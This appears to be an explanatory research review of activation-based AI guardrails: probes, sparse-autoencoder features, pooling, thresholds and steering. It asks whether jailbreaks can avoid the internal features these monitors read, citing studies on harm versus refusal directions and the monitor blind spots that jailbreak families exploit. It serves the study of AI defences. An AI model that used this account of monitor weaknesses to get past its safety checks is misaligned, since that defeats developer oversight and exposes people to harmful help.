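# Can jailbreaks avoid the internal features that AI guardrails monitor?

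## What is a guardrail that watches a model's internal features?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, write text in response to users' requests. Developers train them to decline requests for dangerous help, but this training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. Developers therefore add further checks, called guardrails, around the model.

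A feature-level guardrail monitors the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. Some patterns in those numbers, which researchers call features, track a recognisable property of the text or the task, for instance that a request concerns weapons. The guardrail reads chosen features and blocks, escalates or alters a response when they appear. Older guardrails instead check whether the text of the prompt, the reply or both looks harmful.

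Google has put monitors of this kind into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic built one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The field is young, though, and according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the limits of many monitoring techniques remain poorly understood.

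### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update to every token's list, based on that token and the ones before it, and adds the update to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and a token's list at a given layer is called an activation.

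Each activation contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers.

The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The activation at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a monitor can score each token as soon as it appears. For the same reason, the model computes a token's activation identically whether it is processing finished text or writing the token itself. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) use this property in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. It lets developers train a detector on existing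 conversations and run it unchanged on new replies.

Activations are raw numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that translates them into English descriptions. Most guardrails use a much cruder method that needs much less computation. They extract only one or a few properties from the activations.

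### Directions and probes

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless prompts through a model and records the activation at one layer for each. The harmful prompts tend to cluster in one region and the harmless ones in another. An arrow from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one is the difference-of-means direction:

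v = (average of the harmful activations) − (average of the harmless activations)

Even something as complicated as harmfulness can line up along a single direction in a model's activations. The usual explanation is that later layers take in the residual stream largely through weighted sums, so information stored along a direction is easy for them to use, and training favours storing it that way. This is a tendency, and nobody has shown that it always holds. Some of the better evidence comes from intervention. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one such direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing, so the direction affects the model's behaviour and is more than a statistical by-product.

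A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest and commonest, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1, which can be treated as an estimated probability of harm. If this value exceeds a threshold τ, the guardrail acts. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until labelled harmful examples get values near 1 and harmless ones get values near 0. This takes little data, and Tsatsos used 450 prompts.

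### A worked example

For example, if an activation had only three numbers, the harmful training prompts might have the average activation (2, 0, 1) and the harmless ones (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives v = (2, −1, 0). The third number is zero because its average is the same in both groups. With v as the weights, b = −1.5 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

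The activations in the table are invented, but the first two requests follow the pattern of XSTest, a public test set that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones containing the same alarming words.

| Request | Activation | Score s | σ(s) | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process (harmless) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.3) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 | passes |
| How to kill a person (harmful) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.4) | 4.0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 | flagged |
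| A harmful request with a different internal state | (0.5, 1.0, 3.0) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 | passes |

The last row has the same score as the first, although its third number is ten times as large, because that number has a weight of zero. Changes to the watched numbers can also cancel out. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the second activation gives (3.0, 2.5, 0.4), which increases both watched numbers, but the score is still 6.0 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. Tsatsos explains that, in general, the score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so moving perpendicular to w doesn't change it. With 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w.

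This geometric argument leaves open whether a jailbreak can avoid the guardrail. A user controls the activations only through the words of the prompt, and those words have to leave the model in a state from which it still carries out the harmful task. Only experiments on real models can show whether such states exist off the watched direction and whether any prompt reaches them.

### From many tokens to one score

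A probe gives one score per token, but a guardrail must make one decision per prompt or reply. Pooling combines the token scores so the guardrail can make that decision, and the choice of pooling method matters more than it may seem. For example, a prompt might have ten tokens, nine with a score of −2 and one with a score of +4.

- Mean pooling averages them all and gives −1.4, below a threshold of zero. A short harmful passage disappears in a long harmless text.
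- Maximum pooling keeps the highest score, +4, and the guardrail acts. It also acts when the one high score is a fluke.
- Rolling pooling averages over a short window of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. With a window of two tokens the result is +1.
- Attention pooling computes a weighted average and learns from training data which tokens deserve weight. If the high-scoring token gets a weight of 0.6 and the others share the remaining 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.6.

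Kramár and colleagues tried all of these on Gemini, along with an exponential moving average. This average mixes each new token's score with the running value, so older scores fade. They also designed a probe with several learned sets of weights, each of which keeps only its highest-scoring token, so that a long text cannot dilute the score of a brief harmful passage.

Cunningham and colleagues were more concerned about false alarms caused by stray scores. Their probe runs while Claude is still writing, and one alarm stops the rest of the reply. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single high score would not stop a harmless answer. Each training label applied to a whole conversation, but a conversation can begin innocently and turn harmful later, and a naive method would train the probe to score the innocent opening as partly harmful. They therefore weighted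 the training errors towards the tokens with the highest scores, which let the probe rate the opening as harmless without penalty.

### Sparse autoencoders and rules

A probe starts from a property that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them:

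f = J(E h + e)  ĥ = D f + d

E and D are tables of learned weights, and e and d are learned constants. The list f is much longer than h; the dictionaries that Mallagundla and Patel used hold 16,384 features per layer. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of h and penalises active features, so only a small fraction of the entries in f differ from zero on any one token. In their dictionaries, J is a function called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's value if it is above that feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Many of the features respond to a single recognisable concept. A developer can pick out those that seem linked to harm and set a guardrail on them, though no dictionary covers everything a model represents.

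Researchers disagree about whether using autoencoder features improves detection. In their review of earlier work, Mallagundla and Patel cite one comparison that found no consistent gain over ordinary baselines and another in which linear probes did better on unfamiliar harmful requests. The Japanese company Rakuten, however, used probes on autoencoder features to detect personal data in live traffic, and these carried over to real use better than other probes did. In Mallagundla and Patel's own tests, which covered business topics rather than harm, detectors on raw activations had to be several times larger to match those on autoencoder features.

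A guardrail can also combine features by rule. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains one classifier to recognise many small elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and then defines rules that combine them. One rule against phishing triggers a refusal if the model is creating content and that content tells its reader to click something, grant something or hand over personal information. Either condition alone is common in innocent work. In most of the paper's experiments, an element counts as present if it has appeared on any token in the conversation so far, which is a form of maximum pooling.

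### Steering

The methods described so far only read activations, but steering changes them. It alters a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction while the model runs. Adding is h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and its sign determines whether the property grows or shrinks. Removing means subtracting the part of h that lies along v. In the worked example, the flagged activation (2.0, 0.5, 0.4) would become (0.6, 1.2, 0.4), whose weighted sum with v is zero. The third number doesn't change, so steering is as narrow as the probe.

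Constant steering applies the change to every request, so it can also make the model refuse more harmless ones. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared three steering methods on three models. The strongest method cut the success rate of one known jailbreak from 41% to 31%, but the share of harmless prompts that the models refused rose from about 21% to 28%. Adding a simple contrast direction hardly changed either rate.

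Conditional steering changes a model's activations only when a detector fires. CAST, a 2024 method by Lee and colleagues, works this way. GAVEL's rules can also trigger steering, or they can stop the model or replace its reply with a prepared one. Making steering conditional leaves most harmless requests untouched. But if the detector's score stays low, no steering takes place, even if it would have worked.

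### Thresholds and errors

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. For example, if three harmful requests score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and three harmless ones score −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0, a threshold of zero gives a recall of two-thirds and no false positives. Lowering the threshold to −1.25 raises recall to 100%, but it also raises the false positive rate to one-third.

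AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, eight of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless case are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Two detectors with similar AUROC can still behave quite differently at the threshold a developer needs, so careful comparisons report recall at a matched false positive rate.

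That rate has to be very low. At 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would flag 10,000 of them. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question, which is much harder to tell from an attack, counted less than half as much as a missed attack.

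A threshold can also stop working when the prompts change. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, another public collection, where they caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. No jailbreak was involved, so a low score on a harmful request is not necessarily evidence of one.

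### Why developers want these monitors

The strongest reason is that a probe needs little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe across all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A developer can therefore screen all traffic with a probe and send only doubtful cases to a slower, better check, an arrangement called a cascade.

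The other reason is that users can paraphrase, so a text filter has to recognise harm in many different wordings. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that the model must work out what a request is about in order to answer it, so a monitor on its activations should detect the restricted idea however it is worded.

Guardrails that monitor internal features are meant to depend less on wording, and on some test sets they do, but wording still matters. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, Tsatsos's probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench the lead fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful and harmless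 requests rewritten in new styles. In all 15, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked requests by harm better than Latent Guard, a published activation monitor. Guan and colleagues compared probes with specialised text monitors on whole replies and found that the text monitors were more accurate, but the probes needed far less computation.

Activation monitors also have a maintenance problem that text filters lack. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) explains that a text filter works with any model, while a probe depends on how one particular version arranges its activations. But when Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to eight successors without retraining, their accuracy barely changed, so the dependence may be weaker than it sounds.

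### The question

Can a jailbreak avoid the features that a guardrail monitors? For a given prompt the answer is yes if three things hold together:

1. The request is harmful, in the sense that the safeguard exists to stop it.
2. The model complies and gives real help.
3. The monitored score stays at or below the threshold throughout.

The case changes if any one of these conditions is missing. If the model refuses, a low score does no harm. If the model complies and the score crosses the threshold, the jailbreak has overcome the model's training but not the guardrail. The second condition is also a matter of degree. Disguising a request or a response can make the model's answers worse, a loss known as the capability cost, and an answer too poor to use hardly counts as help.

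The third condition covers two situations. In one, the harm-linked features appear as usual but slightly too weakly to be flagged, and a lower threshold would catch the request but cause more false alarms. In the other, the features hardly appear, so the score looks like that of an innocent request and no workable threshold would catch it. Researchers use the term "obfuscated activations" for internal states that look harmless to a monitor while the model behaves harmfully. A count of missed attacks combines both situations, so telling them apart requires the scores themselves.

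Mishra and colleagues model a monitor's score as a mixture of two signals: a judgment of the request, built from features such as its topic and the act it asks for, and the model's plan to refuse. On everyday data the two signals are correlated, so both seem to detect harm well. When a jailbreak works, the model no longer plans to refuse, so a monitor that has mostly learned to detect that plan will give a low score even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Developers want an internal monitor to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and this monitor would miss them.

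What a test result shows depends on what the tester could see. A tester with full access has the model's weights, its activations and the monitor, and can compute the score for any prompt. If this tester succeeds, that proves a blind spot exists, but not that an ordinary user could find it. A tester who sees only replies, as an ordinary user does, cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or the guardrail, or how close the score was to the threshold. If this tester succeeds, the danger is practical, but the replies don't show whether the features were inactive or activated too weakly. If this tester fails, a blind spot may still exist. A third kind of tester has intermediate access, seeing the replies and also the monitor's verdict or score. At any level of access, a test is adaptive if the tester knows about the defence and adjusts to it, so a test that uses only old, fixed jailbreaks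 is not adaptive.

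## Where does a harmful request appear inside the model, and do jailbreaks move it?

When a jailbreak works, the model answers a request that it would otherwise refuse, so its activations must differ somewhere from those that the plain request produces. A guardrail can still catch the request if the numbers it reads look harmful. There are four possibilities, and one jailbreak can combine several of them:

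1. The harm signal stays in place. The activations look much as they do for any harmful request, but the model answers anyway, because something else outweighs the signal or bypasses it.
2. The signal to refuse falls, while recognition of harm remains.
3. The harm signal appears somewhere else: at another layer, on another token or along another direction.
4. The model never represents the request as harmful.

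"Recognition" is shorthand here. It means that the activations resemble those that plainly harmful requests produce.

| Inside the model | A monitor that reads harm | A monitor that reads refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The harm signal stays in place | fires | usually fires |
| Refusal falls, recognition of harm remains | fires | misses |
| The harm signal appears elsewhere | misses, unless it also reads the new place | depends on the refusal signal |
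| The model never represents the request as harmful | misses | usually misses |

If the harm signal has moved, a developer can add a second monitor where it now appears. If the model never represents the request as harmful, monitoring that model for harm won't help, and the developer needs another kind of check, such as a different model that reads the same text.

### One refusal direction, then several

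*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) began this line of research by studying refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat software wraps each message in fixed formatting tokens, a few of which come between the user's last word and the reply. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer and each of these tokens by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

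The researchers could stop refusals by removing this direction, and they could also make the models refuse harmless requests by adding it. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous".

Arditi and colleagues also tested one known jailbreak on the smallest model. It lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while adding random text left it high. They note that an earlier study by Zou and colleagues found that attacks of this kind hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results conflict only if harmfulness and refusal are the same thing inside the model. Arditi and colleagues wrote that the meaning of their direction was unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

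Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 11 groups. Some groups contained unsafe prompts, while others contained prompts that asked for something the model can't do, left out necessary information, or were harmless but alarming enough to trigger a refusal. For each group, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

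That figure is hard to interpret because most of the groups share one pool of harmless prompts, so most of the arrows start from about the same point. If that starting point and the ends of two arrows are unrelated and equally far from each other, they form an equilateral triangle. The arrows then meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. So a value near 0.5 is roughly what one would expect if two kinds of refusal had nothing in common except their distance from the harmless pool.

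Steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the trade-off between the two was about the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing a direction had a less uniform effect. Without the safety direction, the model refused far fewer unsafe requests but still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to a style or subject.

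In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A guardrail that monitors one refusal direction may therefore cover only part of the mechanism, though probably a large part for safety refusals.

### Harm and refusal on different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) may resolve the conflict over what Arditi's direction means. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction, where the model has just read the whole request, with those at the last formatting token before the reply, where the model is about to start answering.

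Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so typical prompts can't show whether an internal feature tracks harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. The activations therefore tracked harm at the earlier position and whether the model would refuse at the later one.

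The clusters alone weren't conclusive, so the researchers also ran an intervention. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Agreeing usually goes with complying, but here a yes means that the request is harmful. Steering harmless instructions along the harm direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering them along the refusal direction usually left it at no. This difference suggests that the two directions carry different information.

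Other groups have found a similar split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *LLM-VA* that the decision to answer and the judgment of whether an input is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Mishra and colleagues checked the two token positions on 15 models, controlling for the content of the request. They compared pairs of models using only prompts that exactly one of the two refused, which left 115 to 317 prompts per pair. A score that depends only on the request can't show which model refused, so their statistic is zero for such a score. For a direct estimate of each model's own chance of refusing, the statistic was 0.45 to 0.49. By this and two related tests, scores at the end of the instruction were largely independent of the model's decision, while scores just before the reply followed it.

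A related test examined Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on the harm signal. Higher Latent Guard scores were associated with a higher chance of refusal, even with the harm label and the other models' refusals held fixed. Each standard deviation raised the odds by a factor of about 1.4. This does not by itself show that the refusal decision leaks into the score, because Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier with no access to the model's activations, gave a factor of about 1.9. Some requests are easier to refuse, and any reasonable measure of harm will reflect that.

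The refusal signal was the better detector in these tests. Monitors reading the model's activations just before its reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate. Much of the gain came from prompts where the model hedged or refused in unusual words, which the researchers' automatic count had treated as answers.

A monitor that mixes the harm and refusal signals can miss a jailbreak, as an invented example shows. Suppose one number in the activation tracks harm and another tracks refusal. In the training data, refused harmful prompts average (3, 3) and harmless prompts average (0, 0). The difference-of-means direction is (3, 3), so a typical refused prompt scores 9 + 9 = 18, a typical harmless one scores 0, and the halfway threshold is 9. If a jailbreak removes the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal untouched, the activation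 is (3, 0) and its score is 9, which doesn't exceed the threshold. A monitor that used only the first number would score it like any other harmful request.

### Different jailbreaks lower different signals

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts overall, while the harm signal stayed strong for only some kinds of jailbreak. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But Mishra and colleagues tested more models with a different set of rewritten prompts and found that the same kind of reading failed under persuasive framing. Developers evidently can't count on the harm signal surviving a jailbreak, perhaps partly because such readings depend on surface wording.

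Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the most useful evidence for sorting jailbreaks by the four possibilities. They computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction just before the reply, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They then measured both signals for successful jailbreaks from three known families, with these results for a late layer of the Llama model:

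- One family left the harm signal strong and lowered the refusal signal.
- Another lowered the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- The last lowered both, so that its prompts lay close to harmless ones.

A harm monitor that reads the prompt would do well against the first of these families and badly against the other two. The second family's result is odd because Chua and colleagues say jailbreaks work by suppressing one signal or the other, yet here the refusal signal was active and the model still complied. A monitor that read the refusal signal might have caught these prompts.

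The researchers then computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. For two of the families, both signals returned to about the strength seen in ordinary harmful replies. For the family that had lowered both, the signals returned only partly, but enough to separate the replies from harmless ones. If only the prompt is measured, it looks as if the model never represents this last family's requests as harmful, but measuring the reply as well suggests that the signal appears on later tokens.

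This favours guardrails that score replies as well as prompts, as Anthropic's probe does, but two things weaken the case for them. The comparison shows each family at the token where its signal was strongest, and a monitor that averages over a long reply would register a weaker signal. The returning signal may also be a response to harmful words already in the reply, in which case it appears only after the model has produced some of them.

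What a probe measures depends on the layer as well as the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in layers 20 to 28. A probe at layer 12 would measure a mix of both, even if it was designed to measure only harm, so a jailbreak that lowered only refusal would lower its score. A probe at layer 27 could distinguish the two. This is one argument for checks that compare several layers.

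*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), an older study, tested 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful questions on four open chat models. In most of the models, the jailbreaks that worked lowered the harm signal considerably, which suggests that they succeed by making requests look harmless to the model. But the size of the drop didn't match the success rate. In one model, one kind of jailbreak worked on 97% of the questions but lowered the signal less than other kinds did.

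Ball and colleagues took their harm direction from the tag that marks the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found refusal, so some of the apparent fall in the harm signal may have been a fall in refusal. Ball and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The drop became smaller in three of the four models, as expected if the first measurement had mixed the two signals. It didn't disappear, so the jailbreaks probably did reduce the models' recognition of harm to some extent.

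### Do jailbreaks share a signature?

If every jailbreak changed the activations in the same way, a developer could monitor for that change instead of for harm. Ball and colleagues found some support for this idea. For each kind of jailbreak, they computed the average difference in activations between a question with the jailbreak and the same question without it. Most of these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Subtracting one kind's vector while the model ran also made other kinds of jailbreak less effective. On average, at most 14% of previously successful prompts still worked after any one of these vectors was subtracted, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector.

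As with the equilateral triangle, similarities of about 0.5 would arise even if the jailbreaks had nothing in common, because all the vectors start from the same plain questions. Subtracting any of the vectors also pushes the model back towards the state that a plain harmful question produces, and the model refuses plain harmful questions. The result may therefore show only that all these jailbreaks move the model away from that state.

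Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more stringently in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs*. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 known methods and 300 harmful prompts, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A grading model labelled each attempt a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict that label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half the attempts in the data were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

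When the training data included every method, probes that used an average over all layers were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. A probe's accuracy on the method it had not seen was typically below 70%, and often below 50%. An accuracy below 50% means that the learned pattern pointed the wrong way. More complicated, non-linear probes had the same trouble. The one exception was a Mistral model, on which probes did consistently better with unseen methods. According to Kirch and colleagues, that model had no safety fine-tuning.

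The good results on known methods may also make the probes look better than they are. The methods' success rates varied widely. On Mistral's model, for instance, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe that had only learned to recognise each method could therefore predict success quite well, but it would have no basis for predicting whether a new method would work.

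Kirch's probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, not whether a request is harmful. Their failure on new methods suggests that detectors trained to recognize known jailbreaks from a model's internals may miss new ones too. We can't tell from this failure whether the harm signal survives those methods, so a monitor for harm could in principle do better.

### A separate state in models that read images

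Adding an image to a harmful text request can make vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, more likely to comply. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the models still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. Another explanation is that the image prevents the models from representing the request as harmful.

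The researchers ran three models of 7 to 19 billion parameters on harmless requests and on requests whose text was openly harmful, and recorded the activation at the last token. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model whose results they show, the main direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones, whether or not the model had refused. The next direction separated the harmful requests it refused from those it answered. Linear classifiers separated all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. The harmful answers often contained warnings about risks or legality.

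This fits the possibility that refusal falls while recognition of harm remains. The weak point is that all of the harmful prompts in the main analysis contained openly harmful text, so the separation between harmful and harmless prompts may come from the words themselves. Wei and colleagues chose such prompts because earlier studies had used requests in which only the image carried the harmful meaning, and it was unclear whether those models had failed to recognise the harm or had never been given enough information to recognise it. The two explanations therefore rest on different kinds of request, and both could be right. The warnings are some evidence against both being right, since they also appeared in answers to requests with no openly harmful text, though the researchers identified them by keyword.

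Wei and colleagues also defined a "jailbreak direction", which runs from the refused harmful requests to the answered ones. They computed it on one dataset, but on other datasets jailbroken requests still shifted further along it than refused ones, and harmless requests hardly shifted at all. The direction transferred better than Kirch's probes did, but the test was easier because every shift came from the same kind of change, adding an image.

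### Active signals that no longer matter

The remaining possibility is that the harm signal stays where it was and the model answers anyway. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue for something like this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. An attribution graph maps which internal features influence which others as the model produces an output. The researchers built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat. Each pair had one harmless prompt and one jailbreak attempt, and four of the 30 attempts succeeded.

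Jailbreak success correlated with "path rerouting", a measure of how much the strongest chains of influence changed between the two prompts (correlation 0.46, p = 0.010). Success had no significant correlation with the number of features the jailbreak suppressed (correlation −0.13, p = 0.50). The authors conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass the model's safety features, which stay active but have no effect. If so, a monitor that reads those features would still work.

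The data don't support that conclusion. The comparison prompt in each pair was harmless, so features linked to harm were unlikely to be active on it, and suppression can't be detected in a feature that was already inactive. A fair test would compare a jailbreak with the same harmful request without the jailbreak. The graphs also cover only early layers, whereas Chua and colleagues found that harm and refusal separate most clearly in late ones. There were only four successes, and a standard correction for testing four measures would raise the p-value for rerouting from 0.010 to 0.04.

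Wagle and colleagues report two further problems. When they switched off the three most prominent new features in each of the four successful cases, the model still didn't refuse in any of them. They also tried 500 more pairs, in which the two prompts had unrelated topics, but the rerouting measure was zero every time because the two graphs had no paths in common. The larger sample therefore could neither confirm nor refute the original finding. Chua's study gives better evidence that a model can override an active signal, because one family of jailbreaks left the refusal signal active, although the harm signal had fallen in that case.

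### From a readable signal to one the model uses

If two groups of prompts separate cleanly in a plot, or a probe classifies them well, the activations contain information about how the groups differ. This doesn't show what the information is or whether the model uses it. For example, in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded activations from every layer of eight open models, compressed them into a few factors per prompt, and trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters, with similar patterns across the models.

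Three of those eight were base models, which haven't been trained to refuse anything, so a refusal mechanism can't explain why their clusters separate. The separation could come from a representation of harm, which a model can learn from ordinary text, or from the unusual length and style of jailbreak prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer with high separation doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

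They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak traces in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal mechanism removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The result shows that these layers are relevant to jailbreaks, but it doesn't isolate a harm signal, because skipping a layer removes everything it computes.

Interventions on a single direction, like those by Arditi and Zhao and their colleagues, are stronger evidence that a model uses a signal. But an intervention may put the model into a state it wouldn't reach by itself. Joad and colleagues present their steering as a test of relevance, and don't claim that the model normally uses the directions they found to refuse requests.

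A guardrail can use a signal that doesn't affect the model's response, as long as the signal remains when a jailbreak succeeds. If Rozenfeld and colleagues are right that a model must identify what a request is about in order to answer it, the request's topic should provide such a signal. Answering doesn't require the model to prepare a refusal, and it may not require the model to identify the request as harmful either. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that models with altered weights complied almost completely whether or not they could still identify requests as harmful. This suggests that features tied to the subject and the requested act should be harder to lose than a general harm signal, although none of these studies tested this on jailbreak prompts.

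The models tested also limit the evidence, because all are open and several are years old. Arditi et al. tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua et al. repeated part of that analysis at a similar size. Kirch et al., Wei et al., Wagle et al., Ball et al., and Kadali and Papalexakis all used models with at most 19 billion. A larger model may detect a disguised request that a smaller one misses, which would strengthen the harm signal, but its activations may also be organised differently.

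Most of the jailbreaks were well-known ones designed to overcome refusal training. No monitor was in use, so the attacks were not designed to weaken the harm signal, and the cases where it survived show only that it can withstand attacks that don't target it. Attacks tuned against the monitor itself are a much harder test because they can produce obfuscated activations.

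## What do the monitored features respond to?

A guardrail can miss a harmful request even when nobody is trying to evade it. A probe learns whatever separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and in most training sets the two groups differ in more than harmfulness. Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, and the collections differ in typical length, phrasing and subjects. A probe that relies on those differences does well on new examples from the same collections but fails on a harmful request that looks like the harmless examples.

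### Phrasing and alarming words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers, called probes, on the activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two other public sets. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training.

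Lowering the threshold often wouldn't fix this, because the missed requests didn't score higher than harmless ones. At the thresholds used, the probes flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless set not used to train them. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the prompts in Dolly.

The form of the prompts may be part of the reason. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists largely of commands. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from commands would classify AdvBench as harmless.

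Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes used. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. Counting words is therefore enough to do well on that test, though the probes may have passed it another way. In a more direct control, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request about a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.

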